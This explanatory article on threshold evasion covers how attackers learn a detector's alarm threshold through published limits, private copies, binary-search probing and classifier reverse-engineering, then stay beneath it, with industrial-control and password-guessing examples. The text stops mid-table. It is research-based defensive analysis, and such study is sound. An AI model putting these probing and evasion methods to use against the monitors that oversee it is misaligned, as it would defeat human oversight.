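# Threshold evasion: attackers who know an anomaly detector's threshold and stay below it

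## What is a detection threshold, and why does knowing it help an attacker?

An anomaly detector scores events by how far they depart from normal behaviour and raises an alarm when a score passes a set value, called the threshold. Banks run such detectors on card payments, network administrators on traffic, plant engineers on sensor readings and, more recently, AI companies on what people ask of their models. An attacker who knows the threshold can avoid the alarm without breaking the detector, by keeping the score of harmful activity just under that value. This is called threshold evasion. People who split cash deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit use the same method.

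### Scores, errors and the ROC curve

*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) gives a simple example. An attacker tries to get remote access to a server by guessing passwords. The defender runs an intrusion detection system, software that monitors for break-ins, and blocks any address from which it detects guessing. The attacker must decide how many passwords to try per second, and the defender must decide how many login attempts per second justify an inspection.

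The score here is the number of login attempts per second from one address. Honest users also score above zero, because people forget their passwords and mail programs keep retrying old passwords after they have been changed. When an honest user's score passes the threshold, the alarm is a false positive. An attack that scores below the threshold is a missed attack. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but disturbs more honest users, and raising it does the reverse, so changing the threshold alone cannot reduce both errors.

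The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade across all of a detector's possible thresholds. It plots the share of attacks caught against the false positive rate (the share of harmless events that raise an alarm). Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, describe where different detectors fall on the plot: one that never raises an alarm is in the bottom left corner, one that always does is in the top right, a perfect one is in the top left, and one that guesses at random is on the diagonal. The defender's choice of threshold determines the detector's position on its curve, called the operating point.

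Suppose the server handles a million login events a day, ten of which are attacks, and the defender is choosing among three thresholds.

| Threshold (attempts per second) | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms a day | Attacks missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01% | 60% | 100 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 90% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 2% | 97% | 20,000 | 0.3 |

### Why thresholds sit high

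Fewer than 1% of the alarms from the detector in the middle row are real, even though it catches nine attacks in ten and flags only one harmless event in a thousand. It produces about 1,000 false alarms a day and 9 true ones because the base rate of attacks is so low. Harmless events outnumber attacks by about 100,000 to one, so flagging even a tiny share of them produces far more false alarms than true ones.

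Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), did this calculation for a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each appearing in about ten records. If the detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in a thousand, about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two thirds of them to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to one in 100,000. The share of intrusions caught matters far less. At that same false positive rate, 58% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions.

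The anomaly detectors that Axelsson could find published results for had false positive rates at least ten times too high to meet this standard. Those detectors are a quarter of a century old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products, but the arithmetic still applies.

Someone has to read the alarms, which puts pressure on the defender to raise the threshold. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he drew on studies of control rooms in power stations, mills and ships, which suggest that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. A defender with one security officer will therefore raise the threshold until there are few enough alarms to investigate. In surveys cited in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024), between 20% and 32% of alerts were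 false positives. To reach that range while still catching nine attacks a day, the server above could raise only two to four false alarms per million events, a false positive rate several hundred times lower than the one in the middle row. An ordinary detector would need a much higher threshold to reach that rate, and would miss many more attacks.

### The usual rule for choosing an operating point

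Defenders seldom have to choose by feel, because there is a standard rule. Provost and Fawcett write the expected cost of an operating point as the cost of the attacks it misses plus the cost of the false alarms it raises, each weighted by how common attacks and harmless events are. Two points on the ROC graph cost the same if the line between them has the slope

(cost of a false alarm × share of harmless events) ÷ (cost of a missed attack × share of attacks).

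The best operating point is where a line of this slope touches the curve as far towards the top left as possible. Lisý and colleagues report that people routinely set thresholds this way in fraud detection, watermarking and the search for messages hidden in media files.

Suppose a missed attack on the server is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The slope is then about 100, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile only while each increase of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate raises the share of attacks caught by at least 10 points. Lowering it from 20 attempts per second to 5 easily meets this condition, because the false positive rate rises by 0.09 points and the share of attacks caught rises by 30. Lowering it from 5 to 1 falls far short. Measured in false alarms, the total daily harm is 4,100 at a threshold of 20, 2,000 at 5 and 20,300 at 1, so the defender chooses 5. If a missed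 attack is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, the defender chooses 1 by the same rule.

So the answer depends heavily on a cost that nobody knows exactly, a problem that Provost and Fawcett emphasize. They point out that such analyses assume precisely known and static distributions, whereas the amount of fraud, for instance, changes from month to month. They propose a hybrid of several classifiers that a defender can retune when conditions change.

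The rule also assumes that the share of attacks caught at each threshold depends on the detector alone, and retuning doesn't remove this assumption. That share is estimated from a sample of past attacks, and those attackers did not choose their speed with this threshold in mind. Lisý and colleagues argue that the rule is optimal only when no rational attacker is actively avoiding detection.

### How the attacker responds

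In the model of Lisý and colleagues, an undetected attacker earns a reward that grows with the number of passwords tried per second, while a detected attacker is penalized by losing the address. If the alarm sounds above 5 attempts per second, the attacker does best by guessing at exactly 5, because guessing at 6 brings the penalty and guessing at 4 gives up a fifth of the available speed.

At that rate, one address can try 432,000 passwords a day without an alarm. If all ten of the day's attackers do the same, the detector catches none of them but still raises 1,000 false alarms, so every alarm is false. The daily cost rises from the rule's 2,000 to 11,000 if a slow attack does as much harm as a fast one. The threshold is still useful because a slow attack will usually do less harm. An attacker who might have tried hundreds of passwords per second is limited to five. Against such an attacker,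 the detector limits the harm, and the 90% in the table does not affect that limit.

An attacker who knows the detector's rule and its threshold, or has estimated them, and plans accordingly is a threshold-aware attacker. (Lisý and colleagues go on to ask what happens if the defender draws the threshold by chance.)

Attackers who guess passwords behave roughly like this. Haugsness (2008), in *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing*, described a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours through SSH, the usual protocol for remote access. Of these, 138 came from unique addresses, and there were never more than 20 in an hour. He considered it obvious that the attacker was staying under the limits of the popular scripts that ban noisy addresses. This works because each address is scored separately, so an attacker with a hundred addresses gets a hundred times the allowance.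 Ghiütte, Griffioen and Doerr, in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, also say that sophisticated attackers spread their guesses over many origins because concentrated guessing is easy to see in the logs. Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, responded by first looking for shifts in the combined activity of all sources, then identifying which sources were acting together.

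*Where The Wild Things Are* analysed four years of logs from more than 500 servers at CloudLab, a research computing facility. It found that the best existing rate-counting defences covered 66.1% of the password-guessing attacks in those logs, compared with 99.5% for the method it proposed. The attacks that the rate-counting defences missed were not necessarily all deliberate evasion, since some attackers guess slowly for other reasons.

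The same move has an exact form in industrial control, where the detector often scores the residual r, the difference between a sensor's reading and the value predicted by a model of the system. The score z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r measures the size of the residual against its normal spread Σ, and the alarm sounds when z exceeds a threshold α. An attacker who can rewrite the sensor's reading can replace the true residual with any vector φ for which φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is at most α. The score then never passes the threshold, whatever the plant is doing. *Co-design for Security and Performance* (2019) calls this a zero-alarm attack. The attacker must know the dynamics of the system, the statistics of its noise, the model's current estimate and the settings of the detector.

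All of these attacks are forms of evasion, in which the attacker keeps harmful activity below the threshold without changing the detector. In baseline poisoning, the attacker instead changes a detector that learns from data, by feeding it examples that shift what it classifies as normal.

### What an attacker may know

What the password guesser can do depends on how much they know about the detector. Someone who knows only that it exists can slow down, but without knowing by how much, they will either go slower than necessary or get their address blocked. Knowing the features, meaning what the detector measures, is already a large step, because using more addresses helps if the detector counts attempts per address but not if it counts them per account. The attacker may also know the rule that turns the count into an alarm, for instance that the detector judges each second separately. If they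 know the exact threshold as well, they can make as many attempts as the detector allows and take no more risk than an honest user does.

Research on attacks against machine learning classifies attackers' knowledge in slightly different ways. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detectors that look for inputs altered to fool a neural network, separates a zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware of the detector, from a perfect-knowledge attacker, who has its architecture, training data and output. An attacker who has to estimate the detector's behaviour falls between the two. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) divides the knowledge into parts that an attacker may hold separately: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, and the decision function with its parameters. A threshold is one of those parameters. The paper also notes that some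 attackers can learn from feedback on the classifier's decisions.

Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows most of how a detector works. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), studies often assume the attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and the features. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) calls security that relies on the attacker's ignorance ineffective. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. The threshold makes a poor key because it is a single number that often stays the same for months, and an attacker can learn something about it from every alarm or absence of one.

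Secrecy is also hard to maintain in practice. Axelsson observed that once a vendor sells a detection system, would-be intruders can get its signatures, and Lisý and colleagues note that an attacker may run a private copy of the detector and test attacks against it. Some limits are published. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, an item in an older edition of a widely used checklist for web applications, allows at most 100 failed attempts per hour on one account. The digital identity guidelines of NIST, the US standards institute, cap consecutive failed attempts to unlock a login device at 10. Honest users also have reason to know such limits and argue about them. In ARIN's *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020), an anonymous user asked the registry, which hands out internet addresses in North America, to stop locking accounts after 5 failures and move closer to NIST's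 upper limit of 100.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) says the main reason to analyse attackers with full knowledge is to test defences against the worst case. It notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that did well against weak attackers but then failed against stronger ones. It also acknowledges that attacks made with little or no inside knowledge are the most practical.

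How much this knowledge helps an attacker depends on the setting. *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game (2022)* ran a simplified network attack a million times per configuration and found mean scores of 9.47 for an attacker with full knowledge, 3.82 with partial knowledge and 2.38 with none. The units have no meaning outside the game, but the fourfold gap between full knowledge and none is large. The false alarm rate affected the fully informed attacker much less than the others.

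Galinkin and colleagues think that defenders can rely too heavily on the assumption that attackers are fully informed. In their model, the defender keeps a running estimate of the probability that an intruder is present, raises it as alerts come in, and acts once it passes a threshold. A fully informed ransomware attacker can compute how far the next step would push the estimate, and triggers the ransomware just before the estimate crosses the threshold. They argue that real attackers do not know the alert rates and have to balance progress against the risk of exposure. They report that, on a simulated network, automated defenders trained against the fully informed attacker learned worse policies than they might have. This result concerns how to train defenders, and it is a fair warning against tuning everything to the worst case. It is a weaker reason to count on the threshold staying secret,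 since an attacker who doesn't know it at first can still learn it by trial and error.

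## How do attackers find out where the threshold is?

An attacker can read the threshold in a published rule, work it out on a private copy of the detector, or probe the live detector by testing it and watching how it responds. The first two methods are safer because they send the defender no alarms. Probing works against most detectors that visibly react, and the effort and risk depend on how the defender reacts.

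### Published limits and private copies

The caps on failed logins in the OWASP and NIST guidelines are public, so an attacker can start by assuming that a site follows them. Anyone can also look up the default threshold in a popular script for banning noisy addresses, and some administrators may never change it.

An attacker with a copy of the product can test it on their own machines as often as they like. If the product uses the same rule for every customer, these tests reveal the whole rule, including the threshold. If it learns what is normal from each customer's own traffic, the tests reveal only the features and the algorithm, and the attacker still has to probe the target's detector to find the threshold.

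Some copy protection schemes for music and film hide a faint pattern, called a watermark, in each file, and they may need a detector in every player sold. Freedom to Tinker (2006), a technology policy blog, pointed out that an attacker can take such a player apart to find out where it checks for the watermark. If that fails, the attacker can feed it files and note which ones set off the detector. The blogger and colleagues had used this second method to analyse SDMI, a music protection scheme. According to the post, watermarks work best when no publicly available device contains the detector.

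### Ten probes

Suppose an attacker knows that a login server counts attempts per second from one address and raises an alarm above a limit between 0 and 1,023. The attacker first tries 512 attempts per second, then keeps halving the range of possible limits based on whether each probe raises an alarm. If the limit is 5, then 512, 256, 128, 64, 32, 16 and 8 all raise an alarm, 4 does not, 6 does and 5 does not. After these ten probes, the attacker knows the exact limit.

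Each yes-or-no answer is guaranteed to rule out at most half of the possible thresholds, so no method can guarantee finding one threshold among 1,024 in fewer than ten probes. On a continuous scale, ten probes that each halve the remaining range narrow it to about a thousandth of its starting size, and twenty narrow it to about a millionth.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can set the score precisely, that the threshold stays still, and that answers are immediate and free. (If the defender draws the threshold by chance, the attacker has to repeat probes and average the answers, which a later section covers.)

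### When answers are costly, late or hidden

Eight of those ten probes raised an alarm. If every alarm blocks the address that triggered it, the attacker has lost eight addresses. That loss is trivial for someone who controls thousands of hijacked computers, but serious if each probe needs a bank account in a real person's name.

An attacker with few accounts can search in a way that sets off fewer alarms. Going up from zero one unit at a time sets off only one alarm but may take 1,023 probes. An attacker who can risk two alarms can go up in large steps until one sets off an alarm, then return to the last safe level and go up from there one unit at a time. The table gives the largest number of probes needed to find the exact limit.

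| Alarms the attacker can afford | Probes needed at worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 |

Attackers seldom need the exact limit, though. If the limit is 5 attempts per second, an attacker who tries 1, 2, 4 and then 8 loses one address and learns that 4 is safe, which is only a fifth slower than the limit. Doubling always finds a safe rate above half the limit and sets off a single alarm. Raising the rate in steps of 10% also sets off one alarm, and gets within about 10% of the limit in at most about 70 probes. So if each alarm gets an address or account blocked, the attacker loses roughly one in getting a good estimate.

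Delaying bans slows the search. If the server bans addresses only at midnight, finding the threshold by repeated halving takes ten days, because the attacker needs the result of each probe to choose the next. An attacker with more addresses can probe in parallel. Testing 31 evenly spaced speeds, one per address, narrows the range to 1/32 of its size in one day, and another 31 addresses find the threshold the next day. The attacker uses 62 probes instead of ten but saves eight days. Delay therefore works best where new addresses or accounts are also expensive.

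An attacker learns nothing from a probe if the defender records the alarm without visibly reacting. But the defender then has to let the activity continue or pretend that it is failing. For example, a server could answer "wrong password" to every login from a suspicious address, but the attacker can check for this by logging in to an account they own.

Even if hiding succeeds, the attacker may still see other people's activity and learn who gets banned. Finding the threshold this way is much slower than probing, because locating it to within a thousandth of its range takes about 2,000 observations spread evenly at random, compared with ten well-chosen probes.

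### Reverse-engineering a whole classifier

Most detectors combine many features into one score, so the attacker also has to find out which features matter. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) defines this problem precisely. The attacker knows the features, has one example that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and can submit any other example and see the verdict. Each example is rated by how far it departs from what the attacker would ideally send, such as the number of words a spammer has to change in the ideal sales pitch. The attacker wants an example that passes and departs as little as possible, or only slightly more, and doesn't need to learn the rest of the classifier. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the classifier's description.

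A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and flags the example if the sum exceeds a threshold. When the features are continuous, the attack works as follows:

1. Start from the flagged example and change its features one at a time to match the example that passes. When the verdict flips, the last feature changed must matter.
2. Use halving on that feature to get very close to the boundary.
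3. From there, move each other feature until the verdict flips. The distance shows its weight relative to the first feature's.
4. Take the ideal attack and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the example passes.

This takes about one binary search per feature, so an attacker needs roughly a hundred times as many queries for a detector with a hundred features as for a single threshold.

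Features that are only present or absent, like words in an email, are harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether such a feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. The attacker can get around this by starting with an altered message that passes, then repeatedly undoing one change or replacing two changes with one, as long as the result still passes. If all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

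They tested the method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. A simulated spammer sent variants of a message to a test account to see which ones the filter blocked. The spammer needed a median of 9,000 to 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and on the list of words the spammer could use. In more than half of the successful runs, the spammer changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed to get past the filter. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the spammer never found a word that changed the filter's decision.

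Those query counts are small for a spammer with unlimited free tests, but at 100 test messages a day, 9,000 queries take three months and 261,000 take seven years. Lowd and Meek say that knowledge of the domain can reduce the number of queries considerably. They leave open whether an attacker's knowledge stays useful when the defender retrains the filter often.

*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) shows more generally that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker can efficiently reverse-engineer it to any desired precision. In the proof, the defender has a learning algorithm that, given enough labelled data, finds nearly the best classifier in some family. The attacker collects inputs, labels each with the output of the defender's classifier, and runs the same algorithm. The defender's classifier belongs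 to the family and fits these labels perfectly, so the algorithm will very probably return a classifier that disagrees with it on only a tiny share of inputs.

So a complicated rule gives little protection if the defender learned it from data. The theorem is less useful for estimating how hard evasion is, because it assumes that the attacker sees verdicts on a representative sample of inputs and guarantees only average accuracy over that sample. A copy that agrees with the detector on 99.9% of ordinary traffic can still be wrong near the boundary, which is where a threshold-aware attacker operates.

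Both results also require the attacker to see the classifier's verdicts. Vorobeychik and Li cite earlier work by Nelson and colleagues showing that the problem is NP-hard in general for an attacker who cannot query the classifier. NP-hardness describes the worst case, though, and guessing a single threshold is much easier than that.

### Watermark detectors, an early case

Digital watermarking researchers had been studying these attacks since the 1990s, with little contact with machine learning researchers. *Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018) describes the parallel between the two fields and cites watermark attacks that Cox and Linnartz described in 1997. A simple watermark detector measures how strongly an image correlates with a secret pattern and reports a watermark if the correlation passes a threshold. The attacker tries to push the correlation just below the threshold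 while damaging the image as little as possible.

*New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) attributes a well-known family of these attacks to the attacker's unlimited access to the detector. *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness against sensitivity* (2006) reports that, for a wide class of detectors, the number of tests needed to estimate the watermark generally grows in proportion to the size of the signal. The number of tests grows similarly in Lowd and Meek's feature-by-feature search on linear classifiers.

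A contest called Break Our Watermarking System gave researchers three watermarked images, online access to a detector whose design was secret, and three months. Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007), in *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, describe how they got the best average image quality in the contest's first phase. They submitted images so badly damaged that few detectors should still have found the watermark. They learned what kind of features this detector used when it still found the watermark in an image altered in 8-by-8 blocks of pixels.

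They later developed an automatic way to estimate a threshold. It starts with a marked image and repeatedly adds random noise, undoing any addition that makes the watermark undetectable. The image drifts along the edge of the region where the detector responds. For a common type of detector, this region is a cone whose width depends on the threshold, so the angle between two such drifts reveals the width and therefore the threshold. On a detector they built with a threshold of 0.5, this took 1,016 queries on average. An unmarked image would set off that detector about twice in 10³³ tries, so nobody could have found its threshold by running ordinary images through it. In the contest, Craver and colleagues needed only dozens of queries, partly because they knew how people usually design watermarks.

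### How much is exact knowledge worth?

Some attackers can do nearly as well without finding the threshold. Ghaeini, Tippenhauer and Zhou (2019), in *Zero Residual Attacks on Industrial Control Systems and Stateful Countermeasures*, studied detectors that use CUSUM, a test that accumulates evidence over time. At each step, CUSUM adds the size of the residual to a running sum S and subtracts an allowance b:

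S(new) = max(0, S(old) + |r| − b)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds the threshold τ. The designer sets b slightly above the usual residuals, so S normally stays near zero.

The zero-residual attack, ZeRA, keeps every residual at or below b, so the detector's running sum never leaves zero and the value of the threshold τ makes no difference. Researchers implemented it on a working water-treatment testbed, aiming to make a tank overflow while the reported water level looked normal. The false readings had residuals 0.7 times as large as the natural ones.

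An attacker who also knew τ could do slightly better by using a residual of τ + b once and b at every step after that. If τ is ten times b, the residuals add up to 1,010b over 1,000 steps, which is 1% more than the 1,000b for an attacker who knows only b.

The attacker must instead be able to rewrite sensor traffic and have a good model of the plant. They also need running estimates of the real water level and of the level that the detector's model computes from the false readings. Ghaeini and colleagues say that the attack needs no knowledge of the detector's settings, but their procedure checks each false reading against the allowance, b, so the attacker needs at least an estimate of b and can get a rough one from natural noise.

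They also built a detector that caught ZeRA with precision and sensitivity above 99%. They trained and tested it on data from the same attack, so it may do worse against a variant.

Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, gives a mathematical setting in which full knowledge of the detector's test is "essentially useless" to the attacker. The assumptions are strict:

- The data are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the defender knows this.
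- The attacker sees the whole sample before changing anything.
- The attacker can move each value up or down by a fixed amount a, or leave it alone.
- The defender sees only the resulting values and knows which changes are possible.

The attacker's best approach is to ignore the test and choose the changes so that the altered sample is again a set of independent standard normal draws, which no test can tell from unaltered data. For large samples, this is possible if the attacker can leave slightly more than a certain share of the values unchanged. By Smirnov's formula, that share is about 1% when the other values each move by one standard deviation, 37% when they move by two, and 73% when they move by three.

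A reliable test exists if the attacker has to change more values than this. The defender divides the number line into bins of width *a* and labels them alternately even and odd. More unaltered values fall in even bins than in odd ones. Moving a value by *a* always switches its label, so changing too many values removes or reverses the excess in the even bins.

This attack works because the attacker sees the data first. Suppose an attacker must move each of a million values by half a standard deviation. If the attacker sees the values first, Smirnov's proof implies that any test's false positive rate and miss rate add up to at least 0.99, which is little better than guessing. If the attacker chooses the changes without seeing the values, the average squared value rises from 1 to about 1.25, an increase over a hundred times its normal fluctuation.

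The result does not apply to most real attacks because this attacker doesn't care which values go up and which go down. Someone who wants to overfill a tank has to push the readings in one direction, and a lasting shift in the average would be visible.

### What the defender can withhold

A defender can withhold immediate answers, clear answers and unlimited retries. Quiring and colleagues tested a defence, borrowed from watermarking, that limits retries. The attack copies a decision tree, a classifier made of successive questions, by repeatedly halving the search range along each feature. Without a defence, it copied five trees completely, using between 108 and 9,615 queries for each.

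Their defence draws a margin around each boundary and compares the number of queries inside the margin with the number outside. It blocks access when this ratio, averaged over the tree, passes 0.3. Attackers then recovered only 9% to 20% of each tree, while simulated honest users never exceeded a ratio of 0.2.

But this defence also has a threshold. When the attacker sent 40 random cover queries with each probe to keep the ratio down, they recovered all of the smallest tree and between 8% and 48% of the others. An attacker who had half the training data and drew the 40 cover queries from it copied all five trees.

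Withholding feedback also hurts honest users. If a server blocks on every alarm and raises 1,000 false alarms a day, it locks out up to 1,000 innocent people daily without telling them why. None of these limits affects an attacker who tests on a private copy of the detector.

Keeping the threshold secret while leaving feedback free costs the attacker about ten probes, once, and they can pass the answer on to others. Changing the threshold forces a new search, but the defender can't lower it far without causing too many false alarms. An attacker who knows roughly how honest users behave, and how many alarms a security team can read, can work out where that limit lies and guess the threshold fairly well before sending a single probe. (Secret keys, which can hide more of the rule than one number, come up later with AI monitors.)

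## How much damage can an attacker do without raising an alarm?

The login server's limit of 5 attempts per second allows 432,000 guesses a day. The OWASP limit of 100 failed attempts per hour allows only 2,400, or 1/180 as many, because it counts over an hour instead of a second. Honest users would rarely reach either limit. The damage an attacker can do below a threshold depends on what the detector counts and over what period, as well as on how high the threshold is.

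### Plotting damage against false alarms

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to measure this damage. It assumes an attacker who knows the detector's threshold and wants to push some important quantity, such as the acidity of water in a treatment plant, as far as possible without raising an alarm. The attack impact is the greatest harm such an attacker can do against a given detector.

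Each threshold gives one point on their graph. The vertical axis shows the impact per unit of time of the worst attack that stays below that threshold. The horizontal axis shows the mean time between false alarms, which they calculate by running the detector on data without attacks and dividing the length of the recording by the number of alarms. A detector whose curve lies below another's allows less damage at the same rate of false alarms.

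An ROC curve cannot show how much damage an attacker can do undetected, because an attacker who knows the threshold designs a new attack to stay just below it whenever it changes. The share of attacks caught is then zero at every threshold, however good the detector is. Urbina and colleagues point out that the other common metrics, including expected cost, have the same problem because they all depend on that share.

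They also had two reasons to replace the false positive rate on the other axis with the mean time between false alarms. First, security staff can judge their workload from "one false alarm an hour", but to judge it from a false positive rate of 0.1% they also need to know how many decisions the detector makes. Second, the false positive rate is hard to define for a stateful detector, which accumulates evidence over several steps and takes a varying amount of time to reach a decision. For a stateless detector, which judges each step alone, the two measures are equivalent. If it raises a false alarm on one harmless step in 1,000, the mean time between false alarms is 1,000 steps.

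To use this measure, the defender has to define what counts as harm and be able to compute the worst attack. Engineers can often do both for a water tank because they know the physics.

### Results from a testbed, a real network and a simulation

Urbina and colleagues used three settings because no single one gives reliable measurements of both false alarms and damage. Data from a working plant show realistic false alarms, but nobody can attack the plant to measure the damage. A simulation allows any attack but gives less realistic false alarms. A testbed falls between the two.

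Their testbed was a room-sized water treatment plant. One stage controls the water's pH by switching an acid pump on above 7.05 and off below 6.95, and a pH under 5 damages the filters and pipes. A stateful detector caught all of the researchers' first, crude attacks, so an ROC curve would have shown a perfect detector. They then attacked while staying just under the threshold. When the detector used a linear model to predict the pH, an attacker could push it below 5 in less than three minutes. A more complex nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes, but no model prevented it indefinitely.

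In another stage, the attacker made the tank's level sensor report a slower rise than the real one. The tank overflows if the real level gets 0.3 metres above the reported level. Across 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes, a stateless detector let a large amount of water spill unless its threshold was so low that it raised many false alarms. A CUSUM detector prevented any spill while raising a false alarm every 170 minutes on average. That average is rough because it comes from only eight hours of data without attacks, enough for about three false alarms.

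The real network belonged to a large US water facility with more than 100 controllers. The researchers recorded over 200 gigabytes of its traffic and calculated what an undetected ten-minute attack could have done to the recorded signals. CUSUM again allowed less damage than a stateless test with the same mean time between false alarms. Using a second signal that closely followed the first to help predict it reduced the damage further, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two.

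In the simulation, the attacker took over equipment that regulates the frequency of a power grid, which should stay at 60 hertz. CUSUM did better than the stateless test except at very low thresholds, where false alarms came every 2.4 seconds on average. The detector's model mattered more than the choice between these tests, since a model that included the control commands limited the frequency deviation about ten times better than one that used only past frequencies.

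The result also depended on the grid's controller. A controller that responded only to the current error let the attacker hold the frequency away from 60 hertz. One that also responded to accumulated past errors eventually brought the frequency back to 60 hertz, but the temporary deviation could be large, and a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 hertz can permanently damage equipment. Whether this second controller protects the grid therefore depends on whether the defender measures harm by the final or the largest deviation.

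Stateful tests beat stateless ones in all three settings, but Urbina and colleagues found that the vast majority of earlier research on these detectors had used stateless tests.

### Damage when the detector has no memory

The chi-squared detector, the stateless test from the first section, raises an alarm when the score z exceeds α. A zero-alarm attack therefore keeps z at or below α at every step. A short calculation gives the shape of the detector's curve for this attack.

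1. The score z is the squared length of the residual, measured relative to its normal spread. A zero-alarm attacker can therefore choose any residual of length up to √α at each step.
2. In a linear system, doubling every injected residual doubles the deviation that it causes. The attack impact is therefore √α multiplied by a constant c, which depends on the plant and the length of the attack but not on the threshold.
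3. With two sensors and normally distributed noise, z exceeds α with probability e^(−α/2) when there is no attack. If the mean time between false alarms is T steps, this probability is 1/T, so α = 2 ln(T).

The attack impact is therefore c√(2 ln T), which grows very slowly with T.

| Mean time between false alarms, T (steps) | Threshold, α | Attack impact, relative to T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.71 |
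| 100 | 9.2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 1.41 |

Raising T from 100 to 10,000 makes false alarms a hundred times rarer and increases the attack impact by only 41%. A defender with too many false alarms can therefore raise the threshold without allowing much more damage. Limiting damage by lowering the threshold is harder, because halving the impact from its value at T = 10,000 would cause a false alarm every ten steps.

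The slow growth depends on the noise being normally distributed, which makes large residuals extremely rare. Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, simulated a detector whose threshold should have given 5% false alarms. It gave 29.81% when the noise had fat tails, which make extreme values more common. Fat tails probably don't explain the whole increase. Noise of this type would exceed the threshold only about 6% of the time if its spread matched the detector's settings, so the simulated noise may also have been more spread out than the detector assumed.

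Their remedy is to set α to the number of sensors multiplied by T, which guarantees the desired false alarm rate for any noise with the assumed average and spread. For two sensors and a 5% rate, this raises the threshold from 6 to 40 and the attack impact by a factor of 2.6. The impact also grows faster as the defender asks for fewer false alarms. Raising T from 100 to 10,000 increases it tenfold, compared with 41% under the original threshold rule.

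### When the damage has no limit

The constant c can matter much more than the threshold. In a stable plant, each deviation fades by itself. If 90% of it remains after each step, an attacker who adds one unit per step can build up a deviation of at most ten units. In a tank, all the extra water stays, so the deviation grows in proportion to time.

In an unstable plant, deviations grow unless a controller keeps correcting them, and the controller relies on sensor readings that the attacker has replaced. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) notes that the error can then grow without limit. If it grows by 5% per step, it becomes about 130 times larger in 100 steps. Lowering the threshold only delays the damage. At that rate, halving the residual that the attacker can inject without raising an alarm delays a given amount of damage by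 about 14 steps.

Even in a stable plant, the bound applies only to an attacker who raises no alarms. Since the detector normally raises a false alarm about once every T steps, an operator might notice if the alarms stopped. Hashemi and colleagues therefore define a hidden attack, which raises alarms at exactly the usual false alarm rate. If T is 100, the attacker can exceed the threshold on one step in a hundred. The detector's rule doesn't limit the size of the injection on that step, so the attack's impact has no mathematical bound. In practice, the sensor's range limits the injection, and an operator who investigates the alarm will see an unusually high score.

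### Damage when the detector has memory

CUSUM limits the attacker more tightly because it accumulates residuals over time. Unlike the version in the previous section, the one in standard quality-control tables keeps separate running sums for upward and downward deviations. Suppose the allowance b is 0.5 standard deviations and the alarm sounds when either sum exceeds 5 standard deviations. An attacker who can cancel the natural noise, and so set each residual exactly, can inject 5.5 standard deviations in the first step, which brings the sum to 5. After that, the attacker can inject only 0.5 per step. Over 100 steps, the total is 5.5 + 99 × 0.5 = 55 standard deviations.

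A stateless detector that alarms when a residual exceeds 3 would allow 3 units at every step, or 300 over 100 steps. According to the standard tables, this CUSUM raises a false alarm about once in 465 steps, compared with once in 370 for the stateless detector. The CUSUM therefore allows less than a fifth of the damage with slightly fewer false alarms.

Over N steps, the most an attacker can inject without raising an alarm is τ + Nb, however the injections are timed, where τ is the threshold and b is the allowance per step. This is because the detector's sum after N steps is at least the total injected minus Nb, and the sum cannot exceed τ without an alarm.

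In this formula, the threshold adds to the damage once, while the allowance adds to it at every step. Doubling the threshold to 10 raises the damage over 100 steps from 55 to 60 units and, by a standard approximation, makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. In a long attack, the defender gains more by reducing the allowance, although this requires a higher threshold to keep the false alarm rate the same. The table compares settings that all give one false alarm in about 370 steps.

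| Detector | Units injected in 1 step | In 10 steps | In 100 steps | In 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless, limit 3 | 3 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
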